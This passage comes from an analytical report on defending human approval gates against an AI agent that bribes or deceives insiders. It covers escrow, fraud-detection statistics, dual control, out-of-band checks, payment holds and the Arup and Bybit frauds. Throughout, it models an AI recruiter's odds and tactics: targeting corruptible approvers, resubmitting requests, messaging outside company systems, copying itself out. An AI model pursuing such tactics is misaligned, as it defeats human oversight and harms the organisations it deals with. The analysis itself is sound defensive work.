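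Andrighetto and colleagues describe another of Gambetta's solutions, in which criminals exchange compromising information so that each can punish the other. With an AI, the exchange would be rather one-sided, because the agent could keep the insider's messages and threaten to reveal them, while the insider might know only the agent's account name.

### Whether escrow solves the problem

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the job is done. This would address both kinds of cheating, since the insider knows that the money exists and the recruiter pays only for finished work. Neither bribery experiment tested escrow, but the referees who kept only the winner's money were in a similar position, and they were the ones whose decisions the bribes distorted.

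Escrow could greatly reduce the recruiter's break-even value. In the assumed case where that value was $90,000, the recruiter paid $5,000 in advance and had a 30 per cent chance of success. If the chance was that low because half of the insiders who took the money did nothing, an escrow arrangement that made them all deliver would raise it to 60 per cent, and the recruiter would pay only on success. The break-even value would fall to about $41,700, before any escrow fee.

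Escrow also involves another person or service that might steal the money, keep records or report the deal. Someone has to confirm that the insider delivered, which is easy when a payment arrives in an account and harder when the insider has promised to overlook something next month. Escrow therefore suits a single approval. Regularly moving approvers to different posts might break up a long corrupt relationship, but it would do little against a single approval bought this way.

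None of this applies to an approver who has been deceived, since there is no bargain to betray.

### How employee fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, runs the largest regular survey of how organisations discover fraud by their own staff. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audits 15 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips. Automated transaction monitoring was the first to detect the fraud in only about 3 per cent of cases.

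The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it, although organisations caught a third within six months. How long it lasted varied with how it came to light:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated transaction monitoring | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip | 12 months |
| Notification by police | 24 months |

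Even discovery after six months comes far too late to stop a payment. If discovery takes a median of 12 months and is equally likely on every day, holding a payment for one day gives about a 0.2 per cent chance of discovering the fraud in time. However, these systems mostly looked for patterns of theft, and a check on one unusual payment can work much faster.

The way the ACFE collected its cases limits what they can show. It invited its certified examiners to complete an online survey between July and September 2025 and received 10,276 responses, but could use only 2,402. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

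The data therefore exclude undiscovered frauds and cases where nobody identified the culprit. The 43 per cent is the share of discovered frauds that came to light through a tip, not the chance that a colleague who hears about a fraud will report it or that a fraud will be discovered.

The 12-month figure could be too high or too low. Asking for the largest case favours long frauds, because losses grow with time. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years. But the figure excludes undetected frauds, which probably include many of the longest. Most of these cases also involved theft or bribery for personal gain, often repeated, whereas an agent may need only one approval and leave no pattern for an auditor to find.

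Late discovery rarely restores what the organisation lost. In the ACFE survey, 56 per cent of victims recovered nothing and only 15 per cent recovered everything. Money can sometimes be recovered, but if an approver has released confidential data or let an agent copy itself to an outside computer, finding the culprit a year later won't undo that.

### The traces that recruitment leaves

A recruiter who contacts and pays an insider can leave evidence in several places. The last row of the table applies only if the organisation, or a company it works with, runs the agent.

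| Trace | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Which accounts or wallets the money passed through, and who else used them | Cash leaves few records, and the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet may be hard to identify |
| Messages | The offer itself, and the times and accounts used | The recruiter may delete the account, or the insider may delete the conversation |
| Access and approval logs | Who approved the request, when, and which records they opened first | A corrupt approval can look exactly like an honest one |
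| The agent's own records | What it wrote, which tools it used and what it spent | Somebody has to read them in time |

People who commit fraud often tamper with the evidence. In the ACFE's cases, 39 per cent involved creating false paper documents, 28 per cent altering electronic files and 17 per cent deleting or withholding them. Only 11 per cent involved no attempt at concealment. Logs are therefore much more useful if neither the approver nor the agent can change them.

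Cryptocurrency played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases, and in 39 per cent of those someone used it to pay a bribe or kickback, which is less than 2 per cent of all cases. Hard-to-trace bribes of this kind remain unusual among discovered frauds, though the figure may reflect which bribes investigators find more than how people pay them.

Defenders' main advantage over an AI recruiter is access to its messages. A company can't normally read a criminal's private messages, but it can record everything its own agent sends and scan each message for offers of money before it goes out. This doesn't help against an agent the company doesn't run, or one that has found a way to communicate outside the company's systems.

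### Acceptance before a report

Tips matter most if they arrive before the approval. Suppose again that a recruiter approaches insiders one at a time and each accepts with probability a. This time, let r be the share of everyone approached who reports the offer, rather than the share of those who refuse. Insiders who neither accept nor report the offer ignore it.

The recruiter succeeds on the first approach with probability a. It succeeds on the second with probability (1 − a − r)·a, because the first person must have ignored the offer, and so on. If the recruiter never runs out of people, adding up all these chances gives

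a / (a + r)

If we assume that each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of accepting (a) and a 10 per cent chance of reporting the offer (r), the recruiter gets an acceptance before a report one time in three. On average, it takes between six and seven approaches to get one or the other. People who ignore the offer make the process longer but don't change the odds of an acceptance coming first.

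If only three people can give the approval, the chance that one of them accepts the offer before anyone reports it falls to about 13 per cent. The most likely outcome, at 61 per cent, is that all three ignore the offer. The approval is then not given this time, but the organisation does not learn of the attempt.

A recruiter might improve its odds by starting vaguely, perhaps with a friendly question about the person's job. Fewer people would report such a message, and the recruiter could make the offer only to those who seemed interested. No reliable figures exist for a or r, so the one in three illustrates how the two rates interact and is not an estimate.

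A report helps only if somebody acts on it. If the organisation ignores half of all reports, r effectively drops to 5 per cent and the recruiter succeeds half the time. About a third of the whistleblowers in the ACFE survey first told their direct supervisor, who may be too busy to respond or may be part of the scheme. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud discovered it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, but the first group may also have been better run in other ways.

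Reports can also fail because nobody connects them. One strange message looks like ordinary spam, and a security team may wait for a second report before acting. The chance that someone accepts before that second report is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. A recruiter can also start again elsewhere under a new name. If it tries ten organisations that don't share reports, and has a one-in-three chance at each, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98 per cent.

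An FBI case shows how linking two reports can help recover stolen money. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri reported sending more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the bank froze it. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier report, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. The account's owner, apparently another victim of the fraud, had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The account number made these reports easy to connect, but an AI that writes a different message from a different account each time would leave fewer clues.

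If a recruiter contacts people one by one and the first report ends the attempt, being able to send messages with little effort doesn't improve its odds within one organisation. It helps much more by letting the recruiter try many organisations. Suppose one person in a thousand accepts a mass-produced message and one in a hundred reports it. The recruiter then has only a 9 per cent chance of success at each organisation, assuming each has plenty of staff, but about a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at one or more of ten.

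An agent can also contact everyone at once instead of waiting for each answer. At the original rates of 5 per cent accepting and 10 per cent reporting, writing to 20 suitable insiders gives a 64 per cent chance that at least one accepts and an 88 per cent chance that at least one reports the approach.

| Assumed response to 20 simultaneous offers | Chance that the recruiter gets its approval |
|---|---|
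| The approval goes through before anyone reads the reports | 64% |
| Any report blocks the approval | 8% |

The 8 per cent is the chance that somebody accepts and nobody reports. An organisation can get close to that figure if a single report automatically pauses the approvals at risk until someone has investigated. A malicious or mistaken report could hold up honest work, so the pause makes most sense for large payments and other irreversible actions.

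## Requiring two or more approvers

Multi-party approval, also called the four-eyes principle or dual control, requires two or more people to approve the same action. A second approver may catch an honest mistake that the first one missed, and each additional person a recruiter has to approach might report the offer. The benefit against bribery depends on whether the approvers decide independently, and they may not. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that pairs of officials who both had to agree took part in corrupt deals almost twice as often as officials who decided alone.

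### Where organisations use it

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, includes a version called dual authorization, in which two authorised people must approve a command before the system carries it out. Each organisation chooses which commands need this. The catalogue has separate dual authorization entries for deleting backups and wiping storage media, where one dishonest or careless employee could permanently destroy data. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk that the two approvers will collude.

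A related rule, separation of duties, gives different people different parts of a process, so that the employee who adds a new supplier can't also pay it. NIST's description, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, says only that this helps against abuse "without collusion". The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, states the assumption behind such rules, that two or more authorised people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone.

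The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under the current text of Article 14(5), given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities don't have to follow the rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

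The rule will apply to this group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start date from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate terms cover systems meant for public authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

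This rule mainly protects against wrong matches. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. That is probably enough to catch many mistakes, but it would be a poor defence against a recruiter, who could look for two friends on the same shift.

### Any two people from a group of ten

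Suppose that 5 per cent of approvers are corruptible, meaning they would approve an improper request if a recruiter made them an offer. Suppose also that one approver being corruptible makes the others no more or less likely to be. A gate with one fixed approver then fails 5 per cent of the time. A gate with two fixed approvers fails only when both are corruptible, which is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of the time.

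Organisations often let any two members of a larger group approve a request, so that work doesn't stop when somebody is on holiday. A recruiter who can choose whom to ask then needs only two corruptible people somewhere in the group. In a group of ten, the chance that there are at least two is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 8.6%

The two terms subtracted from 1 are the chance that nobody is corruptible and the chance that exactly one person is. The resulting 8.6 per cent chance that at least two people are corruptible makes this gate weaker than one with a single fixed approver, even though it requires two signatures instead of one.

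| People in the group | Any one may approve | Any two may approve | A random pair must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 26.4% | 0.25% |

In an open group of ten, requiring a second signature still cuts the risk from 40.1 per cent to 8.6 per cent, and requiring a third would cut it to about 1.2 per cent. But on these assumptions, an organisation that replaces one named approver with any two people from a group becomes less safe if the group has eight or more people.

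Choosing the two approvers at random after the request arrives brings the risk back to 0.25 per cent, whatever the size of the group. Even if the recruiter knows which two people in a group of ten are corruptible, only one of the 45 possible pairs contains both. Bribing people in advance doesn't help much either. A recruiter who has bribed five of the ten has only a 22 per cent chance that both approvers will be among them.

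However, the recruiter must not be able to keep drawing new pairs. If it can withdraw and resubmit a request, ten attempts give it about a 20 per cent chance of drawing the one corruptible pair, and with unlimited attempts the overall risk returns to 8.6 per cent. A simple remedy is to send any repeated or slightly altered request to the same two people. The recruiter also shouldn't be able to choose the timing of a request. If only two people are on duty at three in the morning, a request that arrives then is certain to go to them.

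### Two acceptances before one report

The table assumes that the recruiter can find the corruptible people without anyone reporting it, which may be the hardest part. At the rates assumed earlier, with 5 per cent of people accepting an offer (a) and 10 per cent reporting it (r), a recruiter with plenty of people to ask gets one acceptance before any report one time in three. To get two, it has to succeed at the same search twice, and the chance falls to one in nine. For k approvers, the formula is

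(a / (a + r))ᵏ

The effect is larger when few people can approve. If only three people can, needing two of them to accept instead of one cuts the recruiter's chance of success from about 13 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

The second search may be easier than the first, though, because the first recruit may introduce a colleague. The man who bribed AT&T's call-centre staff asked one of them to do this. If an introduction raises the second person's chance of accepting to 20 per cent and lowers their chance of reporting the approach to 5 per cent, the second search succeeds four times out of five. The recruiter's overall chance of success is then about 27 per cent, not far below the 33 per cent with only one approver.

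The break-even value depends on the same assumption. In the earlier worked case, requiring two approvers instead of one doubles the recruiter's spending to $14,000. If the two approaches are independent, the chance of success falls from 30 to 9 per cent and the chance of exposure rises from 40 to 64 per cent. The break-even value then rises from $90,000 to about $511,000, or from about $23,300 to about $156,000 for an agent with nothing to lose from exposure.

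If the second approver agrees 80 per cent of the time once the first has agreed, and nothing else changes, the two break-even values fall to about $192,000 and $58,000. Both are still more than twice their values with one approver, but most of the gain from adding the second approver is gone.

### Two officials who could each say no

Schikora's experiment tested whether people in this position decide independently. At the University of Munich, 192 participants played ten rounds of a bribery game similar to the one in Bonn, with the same partners throughout. In each round a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the official could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units and earned the briber 16. Each favour also took 24 units from other participants or, in some sessions, from the charity Doctors Without Borders.

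In some groups, two officials had to decide together. Each first made a choice without knowing the other's. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. Any disagreement left after that counted as a refusal, so either official could block the deal.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded | Average bribe (units) |
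|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 3.6 |
| Two officials, splitting the bribe | 42% | 4.2 |

If two officials had decided independently, each letting through 25 per cent of the deals as the single officials did, about 6 per cent would have passed both. Splitting the bribe made the officials a little less willing, and bribers seem to have anticipated this and offered more.

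Much of the increase came from how the officials resolved disagreements. When each received the full bribe, they disagreed at first in 32 per cent of deals, and 73 per cent of those deals still ended in corruption. When they split the bribe, they disagreed at first in 39 per cent of deals, and 53 per cent of those ended in corruption. Either official could block a deal by continuing to refuse, but most of those who refused at first gave way.

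If the officials' first choices had been final, corrupt deals would have succeeded about 24 per cent of the time with full bribes and 22 per cent with split ones. Those rates are slightly lower than the rate for one official, so on this evidence a second official who can't discuss the decision does little harm. But they are far above 6 per cent. Schikora's figures imply that officials in pairs made the corrupt choice about 40 per cent of the time even before talking. Two people choosing independently at that rate would both choose corruption about 16 per cent of the time, so their first choices were also linked. By the later rounds, each official had a good idea of what the other would do.

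The messages help explain why the refusers gave way. More than half of the 132 statements Schikora analysed included arguments about getting the most out of the briber over time, while only about one in eight mentioned the harm to others. When somebody did mention the harm, someone usually replied in favour of keeping the deal going. One official wrote that without cooperation there would be no profit in the next rounds.

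That argument works only because there were further rounds. An official lost 4 units by doing the favour and gained nothing immediately, so the reason to do it was to encourage future bribes. Pairs also seem to have bargained better than single officials. They were more likely to reward large bribes and, less clearly, to refuse small ones, which taught the briber to pay more. As in Bonn, these effects depend on future dealings, which an agent that submits payments every week can offer.

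The experiment also left out most of what makes a second approver dangerous to a recruiter. Nobody could report a bribe, and the risk of punishment appeared only as the fixed cost of 4 units. In a company, an employee who urges a colleague to take a bribe gives that colleague evidence. The bribe in Munich went to both officials automatically, so the briber didn't have to find the second one or risk a separate approach. The main comparison was also small, with only 24 single officials and 16 pairs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a second approver would increase corruption in a real finance department, though it is good evidence that a veto doesn't make two people independent.

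### People who cheat together

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the side that pays the bribe. Requiring a second person made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly, so repetition doesn't always favour corruption when two people decide. This rule could also help against an AI recruiter, since a company could require two people to approve any payment its agent makes to an individual. However, the approvers would probably see an invoice for consulting, not a payment labelled as a bribe.

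There is much more research on whether people lie more in groups. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 10,923 participants who made 87,771 decisions in 21 kinds of task. In every task, a group could earn more by misreporting something, such as a die roll. When people played repeatedly, they lied more if their partners lied, and lying increased as the task went on. Both results count against treating two approvers who work together every day as independent.

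People lied less when their lies hurt a third party than when the money came from the experimenters' budget. Leib and colleagues compare that budget to an employer's funds. If that comparison is right, an approver may feel less guilty about releasing a company's money than about harming a particular customer. The evidence also suggested that groups lie more when members decide jointly than when each decides separately, which fits what happened in the Munich chats.

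None of these tasks punished lying, because the researchers wanted to study motives other than fear. People also lied less in field studies than in the laboratory. The results are therefore a better guide to how approvers influence one another than to how many would risk their jobs.

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) shows how much the second person's pay can matter. In the experiment, one player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported a second number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Honest pairs would report a match about 17 per cent of the time, but these pairs reported one 82 per cent of the time. People who played both parts alone reported a match 55 per cent of the time.

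Matches fell by half, to about 42 per cent, when the second player instead received one euro whatever happened and so gained nothing personally from a match. Many second players evidently still lied to help a partner. The second player is rather like an approver, since the pair's payout depends on the second report agreeing with the first. Paying the two players different amounts may not be enough, because across the wider set of studies, Leib and colleagues found support for the view that unequal payoffs make no difference to lying. An approver's pay should therefore not depend on the approval.

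### Why so many known frauds involve collusion

In the ACFE survey of employee fraud, 49 per cent of cases had two or more perpetrators, and losses were larger in cases with more perpetrators.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

These cases include only frauds that took place and were discovered, not those that a second approver prevented, so the fact that about half involved collusion doesn't mean that dual control fails half the time. A good dual-control rule would raise the share of frauds that involve collusion. Suppose that 100 employees would steal alone and ten pairs would steal together. Without a second approver there are 110 frauds, of which 9 per cent involve collusion. If a new rule stops 90 of the lone thieves and none of the pairs, it prevents more than four-fifths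 of the frauds, but half of the 20 that remain involve collusion.

The accomplice was often not an approver either. In the survey, 48 per cent of accomplices were other employees, 29 per cent were vendors and 11 per cent were customers. A purchasing manager who inflates invoices with a supplier's help has an accomplice, but may never have needed a colleague's approval. The headline figures also don't separate organisations that required two approvals from those that didn't.

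The ACFE suggests that losses rise with the number of perpetrators partly because a group can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations. A large theft may need more people, and a long-running one gives more colleagues time to notice and demand a share. Since each examiner described the largest fraud they had recently investigated, the survey probably contains more big conspiracies than a random sample would.

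The survey also found that more than half of the frauds happened because the organisation lacked internal controls or somebody overrode them. A manager who can waive the second signature doesn't need to corrupt a second person. A colleague who signs whatever arrives is just as useful to a thief, and an investigator might reasonably record only one perpetrator in that case.

### Keeping approvers independent

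The Munich results suggest that approvers should decide privately before they talk, and that a refusal should go to somebody outside the pair. If the two can negotiate until they agree, the more determined one may wear the other down. These rules will also block more honest requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, a single approver blocks 5 per cent and a pair blocks nearly 10 per cent. A short conversation would have corrected many of these refusals. The organisation can keep some of that benefit by letting approvers ask questions where a third person can read the answers.

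Random selection slows approval. If each approver has an 80 per cent chance of being free within the hour, both members of a random pair will be free 64 per cent of the time, whereas a group of ten will almost always have two people free. Letting employees choose any two approvers from the group reduces the delay, but it also lets a recruiter send requests to corrupt approvers. Every member of the group also has to understand the requests well enough to refuse one. That is reasonable for supplier payments but harder for changes to specialised software, where perhaps three people in the company can read the code.

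The approvers should also report to different managers, or one manager could pressure both into signing. Neither should earn a bonus that depends on the deal going through. The person who gave the agent its task should not count as one of the two, because that person usually wants the task finished. Approvers from outside the team will be slower and may miss problems that an insider would spot at once. Rotating approvers can break up corrupt relationships, but it also removes people just as they have learned what a normal request looks like.

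Two approvers aren't independent if both rely on the same false information, so an honest pair reading the same screen can be as easy to deceive as one person. Adding a second approver may also make the first less careful. Leib and colleagues note that people in groups can feel less responsible for what the group does. Suppose one person working alone would catch 80 per cent of bad requests and let 20 per cent through. If two people each relax and catch only half, 25 per cent get through, even when their mistakes are independent.

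Changes to the approval system also need approval from two people. Otherwise, an administrator who can add approvers, reset their passwords or lower the number of signatures from two to one can pass the gate alone, and a recruiter would do better to bribe that administrator than either approver.

All this takes staff time, so few organisations could afford it for every decision. At the bank where human oversight made up most of a customer-service agent's variable costs, adding an equally expensive second person to every check would have raised those costs by nearly three-quarters. Requiring two approvers makes more sense for large payments, backup deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

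Emergencies need separate treatment, and NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. But an exception for urgent requests would be an obvious target, since a recruiter can claim that anything is urgent. It is often better to require two people to start a dangerous action but let either of them stop it. One employee could then freeze a payment or shut down an agent without waiting for a colleague, but bribing that employee would not be enough to release the money.

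## Checking the request through a separate channel

Adding approvers does little against deception if they all see the same false information. Out-of-band verification gives them a second source that the requester does not control, such as a phone call to a number already on file. A recruiter then has to falsify or take over that source as well.

### Four steps, and what goes wrong without each

Suppose an agent asks a finance employee to pay a supplier $80,000 and says the supplier has changed banks. The payment system holds the request. The employee ignores any phone number in the request and looks up the supplier's number in a record the agent can't edit. The employee then calls that number from a phone the agent can't access and asks the supplier to read out its new account number. The system sends the $80,000 only to that account.

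| Missing safeguard | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The system holds the payment until the check is complete | The money leaves while the employee is still looking for the number |
| The contact details come from an independent record | The employee rings a number that the recruiter supplied |
| The confirmation travels over a separate channel | The recruiter answers from an e-mail account it has taken over |
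| The system executes exactly what the supplier confirmed | The account number changes after the call |

Companies can easily give an AI agent control over a record that is meant to be independent of it. An agent that handles supplier payments may also have permission to update supplier records, read the shared inbox and send messages as the finance team. Each of these permissions removes a channel that the employee approving a payment could have used to check on the agent.

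AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide which requests to check through a separate channel. For example, a company might require a call before the first payment to any new account. AWS advises against leaving this decision to a language model that has read the untrusted material the request is based on, because that material could lead the model to classify the request as low-risk.

### What NIST counts as out-of-band

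NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device, such as a phone, that an online service can uniquely identify and reach securely over a second, independent channel. When a user logs in, the service generates a secret that the user carries from one channel to the other, for instance by reading a six-digit code on the phone and typing it into the login page. The service must reject the code after ten minutes or after its first use.

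NIST forbids e-mail for this purpose, because an intruder may need only a password to read it and can sometimes intercept or reroute it. NIST allows text messages and phone calls with restrictions, and suggests that services look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card.

The guidelines no longer accept a method in which the user compares two codes and taps a button if they match. People tended to tap without comparing, and some did so just to stop a stream of unwanted requests. The recruiter who bombarded the BBC reporter's phone was hoping for that reaction. Making the user copy the code across forces them to look at it. For the same reason, it is better to ask a supplier to read out an account number than to read it to them and ask whether it is right.

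NIST's definition allows both channels to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's involvement. An AI agent that can operate an employee's computer or phone could easily break that condition, so a separate device is safer.

A login check is not enough for an approval gate, even if it works perfectly. NIST says that out-of-band authentication is "not phishing-resistant", because an attacker can trick a user into typing a genuine code into a fake page. A login code also contains no information about the payment. For an approval, the second device should display the amount and the recipient, and the code should work only for that transaction.

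### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The South China Morning Post reports that the employee then joined a video conference and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024). Police said everyone else on the call was an imitation, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

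The employee had been suspicious at first. A video call with several familiar colleagues must have seemed like a thorough check, but the requester had arranged it and chosen who would appear. Calling the chief financial officer on the number in Arup's own directory would have been an independent check. The fraud came to light when the employee eventually raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports, but by then all 15 transfers had gone through.

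If the transfers were of similar size, the same conversation after the first transfer would have saved about HK$187 million. A rule requiring a call before the first payment to any new account would have given Arup five chances to discover the fraud.

The request for secrecy probably helped to prevent that call. A fraud in Singapore in March 2025 also involved a request for secrecy. Someone posing as a company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director, a supposed lawyer then stressed the need for confidentiality, and the director sent more than $499,000 (Singapore Police Force, 2025). A company can counter this with a rule that confidentiality is never a reason to skip a call to a known number. Employees can then check a payment without accusing a senior executive of being an impostor.

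### What still works when voices and faces can be copied

A video call is weak evidence of identity if whoever made the request set it up. The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026) describes a faked Zoom conference with Singapore's prime minister and other officials that cost one victim at least S$4.9 million.

Calling someone on a known number is a much stronger check. Someone who can imitate the chief financial officer's voice still has to answer the chief financial officer's phone. Criminals can sometimes arrange this through a SIM swap, which moves a victim's number to a SIM card they hold. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million, down from 1,075 complaints and $49 million in 2023. Some swaps may be recorded under other kinds of complaint, but diverted numbers don't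 seem to be common. A recruiter could also bribe someone at the phone company if the prize were large enough, so a call alone is too weak a check on a transfer of $100 million.

Meeting in person avoids the problem but is somewhat inconvenient. A cryptographic key that the company issued to the executive beforehand also avoids it, because copying someone's face doesn't reveal their key. NIST accepts some systems of this kind as resistant to phishing.

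It's hard to tell how much AI imitation has added to fraud against businesses. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business e-mail compromise in 2025. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims don't always notice that AI was used. Even so, reported losses from this kind of fraud rose only 3 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while losses from all crimes reported to the same FBI centre rose by about two-thirds. Better checks by companies may have offset better imitation, but the figures don't show whether they did.

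### Bybit's signers and the screen they shared

In the largest theft of 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February. Real executives had approved the transaction, and their signatures were genuine. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. Other published totals are $1.4 billion and $1.46 billion.

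Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, says that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. About 30 minutes after Zhou approved it, the chief financial officer called to say that the money was gone.

The three executives who signed all relied on software from an outside supplier, Safe. The attackers had altered it to display a legitimate transfer while the executives signed an instruction that gave the attackers control of the account. Requiring three signatures added little protection, because the same false display deceived all three executives.

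The signers had a second device, a hardware wallet that holds the signing keys. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that device. The security company Trail of Bits, in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), partly blames the device, because hardware wallets of this kind don't show users everything they are signing. Even a careful signer might therefore have missed the switch.

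Trail of Bits recommends that signers use a separate program on a separate secure computer to calculate the transaction's digital fingerprint, then compare it with the one on the hardware wallet. This would probably have stopped the Bybit theft, because either the fingerprints would have differed or the second computer would have shown the real instruction. Trail of Bits stresses that it inferred Bybit's practices from outside and may have some of them wrong.

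Trail of Bits seems to have been wrong when it wrote, four days after the theft, that the attackers had compromised the signers' own devices. DL News reports that investigators from the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems and had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. If Sygnia is right, opening Safe's website on a clean second computer could have shown the same false information. The second device has to get its information from a different source.

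People tend to skip comparing long fingerprints character by character, which is why NIST abandoned its compare-and-approve method. Signers would be more likely to check properly if they had to type part of the fingerprint from one device into the other.

Very little of the money was recovered in the weeks after the theft. By 20 March the thieves had converted 86 per cent of the stolen ether into bitcoin, according to a statement by Zhou cited in the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Communications of the ACM reports that $40 million, less than 3 per cent of the total, was frozen or recovered. Binance said that about half of the assets stolen from it in 2026 had been frozen, so stolen cryptocurrency can sometimes be frozen, but recovery is not dependable.

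### Holding the money back

The FBI's recovery team pursued $1.16 billion in lost money in 2025 and got banks to freeze more than half of it. That $1.16 billion was only a small part of what victims lost, equal to less than two-fifths of the reported losses from business e-mail compromise alone.

A hold makes a mistake much easier to reverse. While the money is still at the sender's bank, the bank can cancel the payment. Once it has left, somebody has to trace it through other banks, often in other countries, before the thief withdraws it.

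The Singapore finance director paid on 26 March 2025. Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025) reports that the director became suspicious the next day, when the scammers asked for another $1.4 million, and alerted the bank. By then, about $494,000 of the $499,000 had moved on to Hong Kong. Police in the two cities traced and withheld the money on 28 March, but a two-day hold on the transfer would have let the company cancel it instead.

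In a larger case in April 2026, someone posing as the chairman of a company's headquarters persuaded the chief executive of a Singapore firm to fund an acquisition, and the firm sent $36.3 million over five days. The chief executive uncovered the fraud by checking with the real chairman, according to Fintech News Singapore. Police seized $9.7 million in Singapore, but about $26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong.

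The UK has given banks more time to stop payments like these. Banks normally have to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Under regulations that HM Treasury (2024) introduced, a bank can hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party, and must use the time to decide whether to send it. The bank can take up to a further 72 hours, according to the HM Treasury memorandum on the change.

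The rule took effect on 30 October 2024, according to *FG24/6* (2024), guidance from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA. When consulting on that guidance, the FCA made clear that banks don't have to use the rule, and there seem to be no public figures on how often they do. The rule also applies only when the bank already suspects something. In the 2025 Singapore case, the request that aroused suspicion came a day after the payment.

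A company can avoid that problem by setting its own fixed hold on certain payments, whether or not they look suspicious. Delaying a $1 million payment by three days costs the recipient about $411 in interest at 5 per cent a year. If the hold would stop half of all fraudulent payments, it saves more than it costs as long as at least about one payment in 1,200 is fraudulent. That threshold is the same for payments of any size, because the interest and the possible loss grow in proportion. First payments to new accounts may well be that risky, while a monthly payment to a long-standing supplier almost certainly isn't. Missed deadlines and annoyed suppliers add to the cost, so the actual threshold is somewhat higher.

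Trail of Bits suggests a time-lock on large cryptocurrency transfers, but a delay helps only if someone can see the real instruction before it takes effect. Bybit discovered its loss within half an hour, apparently because the money had left. Under a one-hour lock, the money would still have been there, and Safe's software might have gone on displaying a routine transfer, so another system would have had to show someone the real instruction during that hour. The lock would also have had to cover changes to who controls the account, because the executives had signed away control rather than approving a payment.

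### When the approver is corrupt

Checking a request through a separate channel does not protect against an approver who has taken a bribe. That person will make the call, or claim to have made it, and then confirm the payment. If the bank holds the payment and calls the same employee, the employee will say that everything is in order.

A separate check against deception offers limited protection because a recruiter can switch to bribery. In the earlier worked cases, deceiving an approver paid off when success was worth more than $30,000, and bribing one paid off above $90,000. Suppose that a separate check catches nine deceptions in ten and changes nothing else. The recruiter's chance of success by deception falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, and the break-even value rises to $300,000. But bribery still pays off above $90,000, so the gate deters the recruiter only when success is worth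 less than that.

| Who confirms the request | Break-even value for deception | Break-even value for bribery | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
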